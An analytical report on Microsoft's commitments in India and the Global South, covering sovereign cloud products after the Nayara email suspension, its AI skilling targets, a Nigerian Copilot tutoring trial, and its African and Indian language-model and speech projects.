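The best explanation is in *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025). Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, found no public evidence that the EU ordered Microsoft either to cut the service or to restore it. EU sanctions forbid companies in the EU to give a listed business money or "economic resources", which the Commission's guidance says can include services. Microsoft has European subsidiaries and staff, and its operations cross borders, so suspending the service first and checking the law later was the safest way to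 avoid breaking it. The Indian government said it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions", but this did not restore Nayara's email.

Nayara had bigger problems than the suspension. Shipowners were also backing out of contracts, and the refinery cut production because it was running out of room to store fuel. Cut-offs like this are also rare. Christakis's other examples include Adobe, which announced in 2019 that it would withdraw its design software from all of Venezuela because of an American order. It then obtained a licence from Washington and restored the software within weeks. Still, a decision in Brussels was enough to stop email at Nayara, an Indian company whose contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary.

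### What Microsoft offers

In December 2025, Microsoft introduced two "sovereign" products in India. One, the Sovereign Public Cloud, runs in Microsoft's own Indian data centres and gives customers ready-made rules and controls, for example to keep files in the country. Microsoft also promised to process Indian customers' Copilot questions and answers within India, though only "under normal operations", and planned to offer the same in South Africa, Malaysia and the UAE during 2026.

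The Sovereign Private Cloud is a bigger change. The customer, or a local partner, runs Microsoft's software on machines in its own building and can disconnect them from Microsoft altogether. If Nayara had run its email this way, Microsoft could not have stopped it overnight. It could still have stopped sending security updates, making the system riskier to use every month. The customer also has to buy, power and staff the machines, and so loses much of the convenience of renting a cloud. A disconnected customer still relies on American suppliers. In Ongena (2026), *Sovereign AI*, Microsoft presents its offer jointly with the chipmaker Nvidia.

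Microsoft also works with national partners. In India, the local company Yotta Data Services is to run Microsoft's AI services on its own Shakti Cloud, though the software comes from an American company.

The table compares these arrangements. It describes what each makes possible, since the details depend on the contract.

| Arrangement | Where data lies | Who can hold the keys | Whose law binds the operator | Who can switch it off |
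|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign public cloud | Normally in the country | The customer | American and local law, as before | Microsoft, as before |
| Private cloud, disconnected | In the customer's or partner's building | The customer | Local law, if the operator is local | The operator, though Microsoft controls updates |
| National partner | In the partner's building | The customer or partner | Local law | The partner; Microsoft can withdraw its own services |
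| Trusted Tech Alliance | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The Trusted Tech Alliance is a group of technology companies that announced shared principles at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Smith and Crampton count 16 companies from 11 countries. The launch statement from the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026) lists 15 from 10, because it omits the Dutch chipmaking-equipment company ASML, which Microsoft (2026) includes. Two members, India's Jio Platforms and the African network company Cassava Technologies, have roots in the Global South.

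The members promise transparent governance and ethical conduct, secure development with independent assessment, oversight of their suppliers, an open and resilient digital ecosystem, and respect for the rule of law and data protection. Smith says the alliance rests on shared commitments, "not on the nationality of the provider". But a government that fears an American order is worried about the provider's nationality. Heise online's *Trusted Tech Alliance* objects that voluntary promises cannot override the CLOUD Act, and the promise to respect the rule of law arguably obliges an American member to comply with a valid American warrant. The alliance may well improve security, but it does not address any of the four kinds of control.

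Microsoft's promises after the Nayara dispute are more useful. In October 2025 it said it would tell Indian customers about any foreign government order to suspend their service and would seek legal remedies to keep the service running, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Updates Compliance After Nayara Fiasco*. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Revamps Governance Model for India's Public Sector after Nayara Dispute* reports that these could include asking a court for an injunction. Microsoft also set up a council of public-sector and infrastructure customers and added internal checks before a suspension.

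If Christakis is right, Microsoft cut off Nayara based on its own reading of a general law, without being ordered to, so a promise that applies only to orders might not have helped. The internal checks could have helped if someone had used them to ask Brussels before the suspension instead of after it.

### Dependence and "digital colonialism"

Critics of American cloud companies also argue that depending on them can constrain a government even if they never cut off service. When a foreign carmaker closes a factory, the cars it has sold keep running, but when a cloud company withdraws, its customers' work stops the same day. A government that knows this may hesitate to tax or regulate the company, or to quarrel with it or its home country. Dependence also grows with use. India's e-Shram platform, which connects more than 310 million informal workers to 18 welfare schemes, runs on Microsoft's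 cloud, and each service the government adds there makes moving more expensive.

*The cloud is the new frontier of digital sovereignty*, from the Delhi research institute ICRIER, bases the Indian version of this argument on Nayara, a company that operated lawfully in India with rented American technology. It wrongly attributes the cut-off to American sanctions and describes it as a threat that nobody carried out. The actual events support its argument better, because Microsoft did suspend the service and the sanctions came from a third jurisdiction, so India's relations with Washington are not the only ones that matter.

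In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that Western technology companies seek control over African societies as colonial governments did, but through supposed solutions to social problems rather than force. Birhane says their products fit African needs badly, crowd out local ones and leave the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap argues that customers can rent cloud services for years without learning how to replace them, because they cannot open or study the services.

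Critics argue that Microsoft's sovereign products could make things worse by reassuring governments enough to buy more, which they call "sovereignty washing". Lawfare cites the scholars Rebecca Adler-Nissen and Kristin Eggeling, who found the companies' version of sovereignty "empty in substance and impossible to implement". That criticism is fair for a public cloud with a new label, but too harsh for a disconnected system where the customer holds the encryption keys.

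Crampton gave Microsoft's reply in a Euronews interview on the sidelines of a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, published as *'AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone,' says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). According to Allen's summary of the interview in *Microsoft's AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (2026), Crampton thinks countries should use the best technology in the world and adapt it to their own laws, languages and values. On this view, sovereignty means that a country controls how it deploys, governs and uses AI. The definition is sensible but incomplete, because a country could have all of that control and still lose access to the service.

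Smith and Crampton also answer the charge that the companies extract knowledge from their customers. They write that Microsoft lets customers keep their AI inventions and intellectual property. Their main argument is still that the Global South needs foreign investment. According to the South African site ITWeb, Didier Ongena of Microsoft says countries should also consider "the risk of not doing". A country that waits for a perfectly sovereign system could go without useful AI for years.

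### What would a national alternative cost?

India has the most serious public alternative among the countries with a Microsoft pledge. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time), a little under half of it for computing. By late 2025 the programme offered researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 AI processors for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

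That is good value, but the whole mission comes to about $250 million a year, compared with $4.4 billion a year for Microsoft's larger India pledge. The budget understates how much computing the mission supports, because private Indian companies own the processors and the government subsidises up to 40% of the price. At that rate, the roughly $550 million for computing could support about $1.4 billion of use. Even so, India would have to expand the programme many times over to replace Microsoft, let alone Amazon and Google.

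The programme changes whose law binds the operator and who can switch the service off. India still depends on American technology, since most of the processors come from Nvidia and the US government controls their export. One of the programme's suppliers, Yotta, also hosts Microsoft's AI services. Christakis thinks a fully separate national system is usually a bad idea because it duplicates costs, can slow security fixes and still relies on foreign updates and parts.

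The critics are right about the dependence but have no cheap way to end it. Smith and Crampton's argument about money is weaker in India than elsewhere, since Reliance alone has promised $110 billion. It is much stronger in Kenya, whose Treasury did not approve funding even for Microsoft's own data centre. But the argument only supports foreign investment, which doesn't require foreign control. A foreign company could pay for a building and its processors while a local company operates them and the customers hold the encryption keys. Microsoft already accepts something close to this with Yotta, though it would presumably earn less from each customer.

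Most customers don't need a complete alternative. A tourist board can work for a week without its cloud, but a welfare register, a tax office or a refinery may not be able to. A government could require these services to have a disconnected system, or an up-to-date copy of their data with a local company that can take over. Nayara found replacement email within days but could not replace the data locked in its Microsoft accounts. Copies are cheapest to arrange in a country's first cloud contracts, before hundreds of services depend on one supplier. In Europe, three American companies hold about 70% of the cloud market, and experts cited in *Europe's Cloud Providers Push Back Against 'Sovereignty-Washing'* think ending that dependence could take two decades.

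## What does the promise to train 20 million people in India amount to?

Microsoft can probably keep its promise to give 20 million people in India "essential AI skills" by 2030, because it needs to train people at only about half the rate it reported for 2025. It is harder to say how much they will learn, because some of its courses last a day, one lasts a year, and Microsoft has not published how many people took each. In a randomised trial in Nigeria, students who used Microsoft's Copilot learned more English, but they also had computers, 18 hours of extra lessons and a teacher in the room.

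### Two goals with the same number

Microsoft wants to equip 20 million people in India with AI skills by 2030. This goal is easy to confuse with its worldwide goal for 20 million people to earn an AI credential by 2028, because Smith and Crampton mention the two in consecutive sentences. The two figures shouldn't be added together, since an Indian student who earns a credential could count towards both.

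The worldwide goal dates from July 2025, when Microsoft launched Microsoft Elevate (Microsoft, 2025). Elevate took over the company's philanthropy and its sales to schools, community colleges and nonprofits, so the same organisation donates technology, sells it and trains people to use it. Microsoft said it would donate more than $4 billion in cash and technology worldwide over five years. That averages about $800 million a year, less than half of the $2 billion it reported for such programmes in the Global South alone in fiscal year 2025. Unless its donations used to be much larger, discounts and training must make up most of the $2 billion.

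At the launch, Microsoft promised the 20 million credentials "in the next two years", which meant by mid-2027. It used the same wording in a blog post introducing its programme for teachers. Smith and Crampton give the deadline as 2028 and don't mention a change. If they mean the end of 2028, Microsoft has given itself another year and a half, and needs to average 5.7 million credentials a year instead of 10 million.

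Microsoft had a good reason to count credentials. According to Digital Watch's *Elevating AI skills for all*, Santa Lucia of Microsoft Elevate said that brief training sessions are accessible but may not go deep enough. But under the Indian goal, someone can count as equipped with essential skills without earning a credential.

### How the Indian goal grew

In February 2024, Microsoft set out to train 2 million people in India by 2025 through its ADVANTA(I)GE India initiative (Microsoft, 2024). It trained 2.4 million in under a year. Of these, 65% were women and 74% came from smaller cities, according to People Matters' *Microsoft to invest $3 billion in India, train 10 million people*. Microsoft has since raised the goal twice.

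| Announced | Goal for India | Deadline | Last reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 2 million | 2025 | 2.4 million by January 2025 |
| January 2025 | 10 million | 2030 | 5.6 million by November 2025 |
| December 2025 | 20 million | 2030 | The same 5.6 million |

The February 2026 announcement repeated the December goal without raising it. It introduced a programme for two million teachers, who count towards the 20 million.

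### An easy pace

How fast Microsoft must train people depends on whether the 5.6 million it trained in 2025 count towards the new goal. The table is based on a deadline of the end of 2030, the date Microsoft's Amanda Craig gave at the summit, according to Business Today.

| | Still to train | Needed per year, 2026 to 2030 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5.6 million count | 14.4 million | 2.9 million | 51% |
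| The 5.6 million do not count | 20 million | 4 million | 71% |

The 5.6 million people already trained almost certainly count towards the 20 million. In December 2025, Microsoft described the new goal as "doubling our commitment of January 2025" and measured the 5.6 million against that commitment. It would be strange to double a goal without counting the progress already made towards it. A month earlier, Telecom Live's *Microsoft announces major update on India’s AI-skilling programme* had reported that the company was more than halfway to 10 million.

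There is one precedent for restarting the count from zero. *From civil servants to college students, Indians are getting trained in AI* (Chen, 2025) presents the 10 million as new trainees, on top of the 2.4 million from the earlier programme. But Microsoft described that target as a new commitment, whereas in December it raised an existing one. *Microsoft steps up India AI game with $17.5 billion* (Das, 2025) says Microsoft will train "an additional 10 million people", which fits a raised target if it means 10 million on top of the old one.

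Microsoft's pace in 2025 was probably faster than the table shows, because it trained the 5.6 million people in ten months. At that monthly rate it would reach 20 million around the end of 2027, three years early. Even if "by 2030" meant the start of that year and none of the 5.6 million counted, Microsoft would need to train only 5 million people a year.

Microsoft has set low targets before. Its earlier goal of training 10 million people in five years required 2 million a year, when it had just trained 2.4 million in less than a year. In its defence, the people it has already reached may have been the easiest to find, since colleges and government offices can supply trainees in groups. A company that wanted to teach people more might also reasonably choose a lower target, since longer courses would reduce the number it could train each year, but it would then need to show that the courses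 had become longer or better.

### What counts as "trained"?

Microsoft gave a detailed breakdown only for its original target of 2 million people. It planned to give 500,000 students and jobseekers basic and advanced training, teach 250,000 government officers about generative AI, and reach 750,000 people through nonprofits. Another 100,000 young women would get in-depth technical training. The remaining 400,000 were schoolchildren in remote and tribal regions, among whom Microsoft would "raise awareness" of responsible AI use and AI careers. So a fifth of the people it planned to equip with AI skills were children who would mainly hear about AI, and only a twentieth were promised in-depth technical training.

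Microsoft has not published a similar breakdown for the 5.6 million, but it has described courses at both extremes. Chen reports on a one-day course for civil servants in Uttar Pradesh, which the social enterprise AISECT ran for Microsoft and the state's IT agency. It covered AI, office productivity and cybersecurity. One trainee, Raghavendra Pratap Singh, said that drafting a letter now took him 40 to 45 minutes instead of an hour. He writes seven or eight letters a day, so this is a useful gain from one day of training, though the estimate is his own and Microsoft chose him as a success story.

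At the other extreme, Microsoft's *Micro-degree, macro impact* describes a one-year, 1,600-hour course in AI programming at 33 government training institutes. At least half of the students must be women. The institute in Indore found jobs for almost 90% of its students, and a recruiter says they start on 15,000 to 20,000 rupees a month (about $169 to $225). In Calicut, nearly twice as many people applied as there were places.

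This is serious training, but only a little over 350 people had taken it by late 2025, or about one in 16,000 of the 5.6 million. Together they would have studied for about 560,000 hours, an average of six minutes for each of the 5.6 million people.

Most trainees presumably received more than awareness-raising but less than a year of programming. Microsoft's *Democratizing access, opportunities, and impact for an AI-first India* divides the courses into foundational skills, applied AI for particular jobs, and advanced development. The foundational courses cover digital literacy, office software, and the principles of AI. Some people may therefore count towards an AI goal after learning mostly how to use a computer. For many of them, that may be more useful than learning about AI, since people without basic digital skills have trouble using AI at all.

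Microsoft's description gives no minimum course length at any level. It also doesn't specify whether people have to finish the course or pass a test, and it names no outside body that checks the total.

Some of the training is also close to marketing. Microsoft's *ADVANTA(I)GE INDIA* offers company teams free courses in Microsoft's own Copilot, as well as in AI, prompt writing and security, through its training partners.

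It is also unclear how Microsoft avoids counting people twice. It works with at least 16 central and state governments, as well as companies and nonprofits. Suppose a student takes a foundational course at college and a Copilot course at her first job. If the partners share only totals, not names, Microsoft will probably count her twice.

Different companies may also count the same person. In June 2026, Google agreed with the state of Maharashtra to train more than 400,000 teachers in 18 months, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers*. If a teacher takes both Google's and Microsoft's courses, each company can correctly count that teacher, but adding their totals together would overstate how many Indians have had AI training.

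Microsoft reports, as its main result, that its Indian programmes have helped more than 125,000 people get jobs or start businesses. That is about 2% of the 5.6 million people trained. The low share does not mean the courses failed, because many trainees were at school or already had jobs. But Microsoft does not estimate how many of the 125,000 would have found work anyway, so the figure does not show what the courses achieved.

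Microsoft could answer much of this by publishing how many Indian trainees earned a credential. It must already count credentials for the worldwide goal.

### Elevate for Educators

The teachers' programme is the most ambitious part of the plan. Microsoft launched Elevate for Educators in India on 20 February 2026 at one of Delhi's 75 CM Shri Schools, government schools that are all due to adopt it (Microsoft, 2026). The company wants to train two million teachers across 200,000 schools, vocational institutes and colleges by 2030, or about a fifth of India's nearly 10 million teachers.

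India needs the training. Under its national education policy, it is adding AI and computational thinking to the school curriculum from Grade 3, so many teachers will have to teach something they never studied. Microsoft plans to offer them credentials and a professional community where they can learn from one another.

Microsoft's government partners could take the programme into ordinary schools. They include the Central Board of Secondary Education, which sets national school exams, and the National Council of Educational Research and Training, which writes textbooks. Microsoft is also working with state education departments, two national bodies for vocational training, and the All India Council for Technical Education, which oversees technical colleges.

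Two million teachers across 200,000 institutions is an average of ten per institution, which could be the whole staff of a small village school or one department of a large college.

Smith and Crampton also say that the programme will expand AI opportunities for eight million students, which is strangely low for two million trained teachers. India has over 200 million students, or about 20 per teacher, so two million teachers would teach 40 million students at the national average. The eight million therefore cannot be everyone with a trained teacher.

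Microsoft has not explained the figure of eight million students. It may refer to students at the 25,000 institutions that are due to receive extra help. That would average 320 students per institution, a plausible size for a school.

Alternatively, Microsoft may plan to count the students as trained. Two million teachers and eight million students make 10 million people, exactly how much Microsoft raised its Indian goal by in December. This may be a coincidence, but if it is not, the programme would supply more than two thirds of the 14.4 million people still to train. It would then matter a great deal whether each student takes a course or only has a teacher who took one. Microsoft has confirmed only that the teachers are part of the 20 million.

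The extra help for the 25,000 institutions is also vague. Smith and Crampton say that Microsoft will equip them with "inclusive AI infrastructure", which sounds like computers and internet connections. The launch announcement instead lists AI Ambassadors, Educator Academies, AI Productivity Labs and Centers of Excellence. The labs presumably contain computers, but some of the other help, such as the ambassadors, is presumably not equipment. The other 175,000 institutions would get trained teachers but none of this extra help, and some may have few computers on which teachers can use what they learned.

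To reach two million teachers in India by the end of 2030, Microsoft needs to train over 400,000 a year. Gadgets Magazine's *2,000 FILIPINO TEACHERS WILL EARN AI LITERACY CREDENTIALS FROM MICROSOFT AND DEPED* (2026) reports that the company plans to train and credential 2,000 teachers in the Philippines by May 2027, a thousandth of its Indian goal. Google also seems to think such large numbers are possible, since its agreement in Maharashtra covers about 270,000 teachers a year in one state. But Microsoft has not promised that all two million Indian teachers will earn a credential, and a short online course is much easier to provide at that scale than training with follow-up in the classroom.

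### Progress since February

Microsoft does not seem to have updated its figure of 5.6 million people trained. At the steady rate needed to reach 20 million, the total would have been about 8.2 million by early December. Microsoft may well have passed that number, given its pace in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell.

There is also no public count of how many Indian teachers have finished their training, though the global programme has made some visible progress. Microsoft planned to introduce a credential for educators between May and July. It developed the credential with the American education association ISTE+ASCD, following an AI literacy framework led by the OECD, the European Commission and the nonprofit Code.org. By November Microsoft was preparing Filipino teachers to earn an AI literacy credential.

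Microsoft has also started new training in India outside schools. In November it announced a 60-day programme to help 3,000 small businesses in four regions adopt AI. Business Today's *Microsoft to help 3,000 Indian MSMEs adopt AI in 60 days* (2026) reports that Microsoft is working with the Indian organisation Samhita-CGF and offers a multilingual chatbot so that owners can keep learning. The programme seems promising because it is longer than a one-day course and deals with the problems of a particular business, but it is small. Even if ten people from every business took part, they would make up 0.2% of the 14.4 million people Microsoft still has to train.

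### Does this kind of training work?

The best evidence about Microsoft's AI in poorer schools comes from Benin City in Nigeria's Edo State. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Copilot could help 15-year-olds there learn English. The researchers work for the World Bank, and the Mastercard Foundation funded the study, so the results do not come from Microsoft.

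The researchers chose nine public schools with computer labs and invited all first-year senior secondary students to apply. About half were interested, and a lottery determined which of them could attend. Comparing the students who won the lottery with those who lost is much fairer than comparing students who chose to attend with those who did not. About 800 students took part, according to AllAfrica.

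The course ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week after school. Students worked in pairs at a computer. The teacher gave them an opening prompt that instructed Copilot to tutor them without simply supplying answers. The students asked it questions, did exercises and received feedback while the teacher walked around the room. The teachers had three days of training, a handbook and a guide to each session. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but students could use Copilot most of the time.

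Students who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not. That would lift a student from the middle of the class to just above 59% of classmates. The gain on the whole test was 0.31 standard deviations, but that test also included questions about AI and digital skills, which favoured students who had just spent six weeks with a chatbot.

The most convincing result comes from the schools' own English exam. Students offered a place scored 0.21 higher, even though the exam covered the whole year's material, much of which the course had not taught. These figures include those who missed sessions. Average attendance was 72%, so the effect of attending was larger.

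De Simone and colleagues estimate that the six weeks produced as much learning as one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, partly because students there learn so little in an ordinary year. They also project that a full year of the programme could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, based on the finding that students who attended more days learned more. This projection is far less certain, because the lottery decided only who got a place, and keener students probably came more often. A gain of 2.2 standard deviations would also put an average student in the top 2% of the class, and there is little reason to expect later sessions to teach as much as early ones.

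World Bank analysts later reran the calculations and got the same results (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*). That is a good check on the arithmetic, but the trial's design still has limits. The students who lost the lottery had no extra English lessons, so the trial compares 18 hours of guided study using Copilot with no additional study. Some of the gain might have come from the extra time and the teacher's attention. A third group with the same hours and teachers but no AI would have shown how much.

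The students were also volunteers at schools with computers. Those who were already doing better or came from better-off families gained more. Girls started behind boys but gained enough to catch up. If Indian schools had similar results, AI tutoring would help most students but could widen the gap between richer and poorer ones.

De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues (2024), which found that a chatbot could harm students' longer-term learning when they used it as a crutch. A version instructed to safeguard learning did better. This is a good reason to train teachers, since someone has to write the prompts and notice when students are copying answers.

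Evidence from India is also encouraging, though it involves an older kind of software. De Simone and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Muralidharan and colleagues, in which middle-school students took after-school lessons using software that adjusted to each student's level. Over four and a half months, students gained 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi. As in Nigeria, the students themselves used the technology regularly for weeks.

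Elevate for Educators reaches students indirectly. After Microsoft trains teachers, they have to change how they teach, in schools that may not have working computers, before their students can learn more. The Nigerian trial tested a full program with computer labs, session plans and monitors, so it doesn't show whether three days of teacher training would help without them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of Microsoft's short courses or teacher training in India.

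Giving students the full arrangement might be affordable. Based on the Nigerian cost figures, the course costs roughly $50 to $60 per student, so teaching it to eight million students would cost $400 million to $480 million at Nigerian prices. That is up to a quarter of what Microsoft says it spent in one year on schools, nonprofits and skills across the Global South. The estimate excludes new computer labs, which many schools would need first.

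Microsoft also has an unusually good opportunity to test its Indian programme, because it cannot train two million teachers at once and some schools will have to wait. If Microsoft and its government partners chose by lottery which schools went first, they could compare students' exam results in those schools and the waiting schools a year later, before most of the teachers had taken the course.

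## Can the language projects make AI work better in African and Indian languages?

Microsoft's language projects can make AI noticeably better in a neglected language at very little cost. Its researchers raised a small model's average test score in Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, from 37% to 51%, largely by training it on more Chichewa text. It is much less certain that this will lead many more people to use AI, because Microsoft itself estimates that language accounts for less than a fifth of the gap in AI use between countries where low-resource languages dominate and other countries.

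### Too little text

Models learn a language from examples, and most languages have few examples online. About 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, comes from just twenty languages, according to *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. They sort languages by how many words each has in a cleaned-up collection of web text. A high-resource language has more than 100 billion words, a low-resource language has between 5 million and 2 billion, and many languages have fewer than 5 million. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online. Icelandic, with fewer than half a million speakers, has a strong online presence, while Saraiki, a language of Pakistan with many millions of speakers, has a weak one.

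Speakers of these languages also pay more to use AI. A model breaks text into pieces called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. Common English words are often single tokens, but models tend to split words in rarer languages into several. As an invented example, if a question takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in Chichewa, the Chichewa speaker pays two and a half times as much and waits longer for the answer.

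Developers may not notice how badly a model does in other languages, because many tests in those languages are translated from English. A translated test can show whether a model can answer an American exam question in Hindi, but most Hindi speakers want to ask about other things.

Zamir and colleagues gave a multiple-choice reading test in Chichewa to a small version of Gemma 3, a general model from Google. It chose the right answer out of four 29% of the time, when guessing would score 25%. Fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English, so most could not use the model in English instead.

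### LINGUA Africa's 26 projects

LINGUA Africa pays for the missing text and speech. The Masakhane African Languages Hub leads it with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and the Gates Foundation, and Google's charity, Google.org, has since joined them. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the partners chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications and announced them at an AI conference in Lagos.

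The full list in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* covers more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers. Of the 26 organisations, 21 are in African countries, and at least ten of the projects concern health. Makerere University in Uganda is building a collection of speech about maternal and child health in five languages. Arusha Technical College is doing the same for Tanzanian Sign Language, and Nigeria's HausaNLP is adapting speech models to four dialects of Hausa. Four projects include Chichewa, and one of these, by the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi, is meant to help women and girls get access to justice.

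Under the terms Microsoft published for the call, a project that mainly collects data can get up to $50,000 in cash and $50,000 in computing credits. A project that deploys a tool can get up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits. Every project has to release what it makes under an open licence, so OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory can train on it too. This benefits speakers whichever company's model they use.

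The size of the fund is unclear. Smith and Crampton gave it as $5.5 million in February, but the call opened in May with a figure of "$1 million+", according to *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative* (Aimuengheuwa, 2026). Perhaps the smaller sum is the cash and the larger one includes computing credits and technical help. Spread over 26 projects, $5.5 million averages about $212,000 each and $1 million about $38,000. Some projects get no cash, since the Masakhane African Languages Hub offers "compute only" support as well as support that combines computing and cash.

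### Teaching a model Chichewa

The AI for Good Lab has also developed a method for using such data, called Bring Your Own Language (BYOL). It adapts an existing open-weight model because Chichewa has far too little text to train one from scratch.

Zamir and colleagues started with Gemma 3, which already had some ability in Chichewa. They collected Chichewa web pages, used another AI model to clean up and expand the text, and added educational material machine-translated from English. They then trained Gemma further on equal parts of real Chichewa, translated Chichewa and English, including the English to keep the model from losing its existing abilities. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers so that it would follow instructions.

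The table shows the results in Chichewa. Model size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Knowledge test | Reading test | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 45% | 29% | 37% |
| The same, adapted | 54% | 55% | 51% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 55% | 43% | 45% |
| The same, adapted | 66% | 62% | 55% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion, not adapted | 63% | 53% | 50% |

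The smallest adapted model did about as well on average as an unadapted one almost seven times its size. That matters in Malawi because a small model can run on much cheaper computers.

Most of the improvement came from ordinary Chichewa text. In a separate comparison, made before the question-and-answer training, raw web pages alone raised the small model's average from 40% to 49%. Cleaning them and adding the English and translated material brought it to 52%. This is a good argument for LINGUA Africa, which pays people to produce more ordinary text in African languages.

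The averages may somewhat overstate the improvement because ten of the tests are machine translations, and a model trained partly on machine-translated Chichewa could have an advantage on them. But professional translators produced the knowledge test, and the adapted models gained 8 and 11 points there, so most of the improvement is probably real.

Training a model on one language can damage its other abilities. The small Chichewa model's score on an English test about toxic language fell from 81 to 42. To repair this, the researchers combined the Chichewa model with the general chat version of Gemma, parameter by parameter:

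merged = base + 0.4 × (chat − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa − base)

The base model is Gemma before chat training. If a parameter is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 in the chat model and 1.5 in the Chichewa model, the merged value is 1.0 + 0.08 + 0.30 = 1.38. Merging restored the toxicity score to 78 and kept most of the model's Chichewa ability. The safety tests were in English, so the model may not be equally safe in Chichewa, and Zamir and colleagues warn against relying on merging alone.

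Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, has too little text even for this method. Several OpenAI models were less than half as accurate on questions in Inuktitut as on questions in English. The researchers built a translator that turns the question into English first, which raised accuracy by 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points. It also scored about four points higher than Microsoft's commercial translator on BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100.

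The third language, Māori, improved about as much as Chichewa. Chichewa is the only one of the three from the Global South, since Māori comes from New Zealand and Inuktitut from Canada. The method should still work for many African languages if they have a few million words of text.

### Speech in six Kenyan languages

Many people would rather talk to an AI system than type, and some cannot read. Microsoft Research's *Paza* introduces three speech-recognition models for Swahili, Dholuo, Kalenjin, Kikuyu, Maasai and Somali. The group's Nairobi laboratory adapted them from models by Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Farmers tried early Kikuyu and Swahili versions on their phones and told the researchers which mistakes caused the most trouble.

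The usual measure is the word error rate, which adds up the words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words spoken. Two mistakes in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 20%. The character error rate does the same for letters. It is fairer to languages that build long words out of many parts, because the word error rate counts a whole word as wrong even if only one letter is.

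Error rates from a separate project give an idea of the starting point. *Edge-Based Speech Transcription and Synthesis for Kinyarwanda and Swahili Languages* (2025) reports rates of 26% for Swahili and 33% for Kinyarwanda, using versions of OpenAI's Whisper adapted to these two East African languages. With one word in three or four wrong, a farmer's question about a pest could easily be transcribed as a question about something else.

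Microsoft Research reports that its adapted models make fewer errors than the originals. According to the summary in Microsoft's *Paza*, some models' character error rates fell by up to 83% when a fifth of their training data came from the setting where people would use them. That best-case reduction would turn 60 wrong characters in a hundred into about 10. The summary also reports that accuracy improves little after 150 to 300 hours of transcribed speech, which is encouraging because a university could collect 300 hours.

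PazaBench, the public leaderboard that accompanies the models, launched with 39 African languages. It now covers 61 languages and 53 models (Microsoft Research, *PazaBench Leaderboard*). Microsoft calls it the first speech-recognition leaderboard for low-resource languages, which is doubtful because *SimbaBench Leaderboard* (Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a speech benchmark for 61 African languages. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues, 2026) compared four models in 13 African languages.

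A common test is still useful, because nobody can tell which system a Kenyan clinic should choose until developers test on the same audio. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes another attempt at speech recognition in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. It used different recordings from PazaBench, so it explicitly does not claim to beat the models tested there.

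Interest in the models seems modest. Microsoft's *Paza* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has shown 176 recent downloads for one of them. Downloads are a weak measure of use, though, because a single copy could run an app that has thousands of users.

### Tests that start with local people

Microsoft is involved in two projects that build tests with people from the countries concerned. One extends AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, to questions that combine text with a picture. According to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*, Microsoft and Google DeepMind lead the work, and the pilot languages are Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. The project only partly concerns the Global South, since Japanese and Korean are languages of rich countries.

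MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) reports that local teams wrote each of the partners' first 7,000 prompts in English, about a situation from their own culture. They checked it with others who share that culture, then translated it into at least one local language. In an example from Singapore, a user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. Simply encouraging the idea would be a poor answer, because "giving a clock" sounds like a Chinese phrase about sending someone off at a funeral.

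Smith and Crampton contrast these prompts with tests that rely on translation. The contrast is fair for the situations the prompts describe, but the wording is still written in English first, so the test may miss slang or the way people mix two languages in one sentence.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which seems to be the published form of this work, covers six places and eight languages. An AI model scores the answers separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. People who know the local language and culture also rate some of them. Separate scores make sense because an answer can be tactless without being dangerous, such as one that encourages giving a clock as a gift.

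The Samiksha benchmark relies less on English. To build it, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2025) interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask, then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 health questions in their own languages. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and another was what to do when older relatives and the hospital disagree about breastfeeding a newborn.

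The researchers also tried the usual approach, having the same people adapt 260 English questions from a real chatbot into each language. They left these out of the evaluation because many had come from the middle of a conversation or mentioned medicines and government schemes that made little sense elsewhere.

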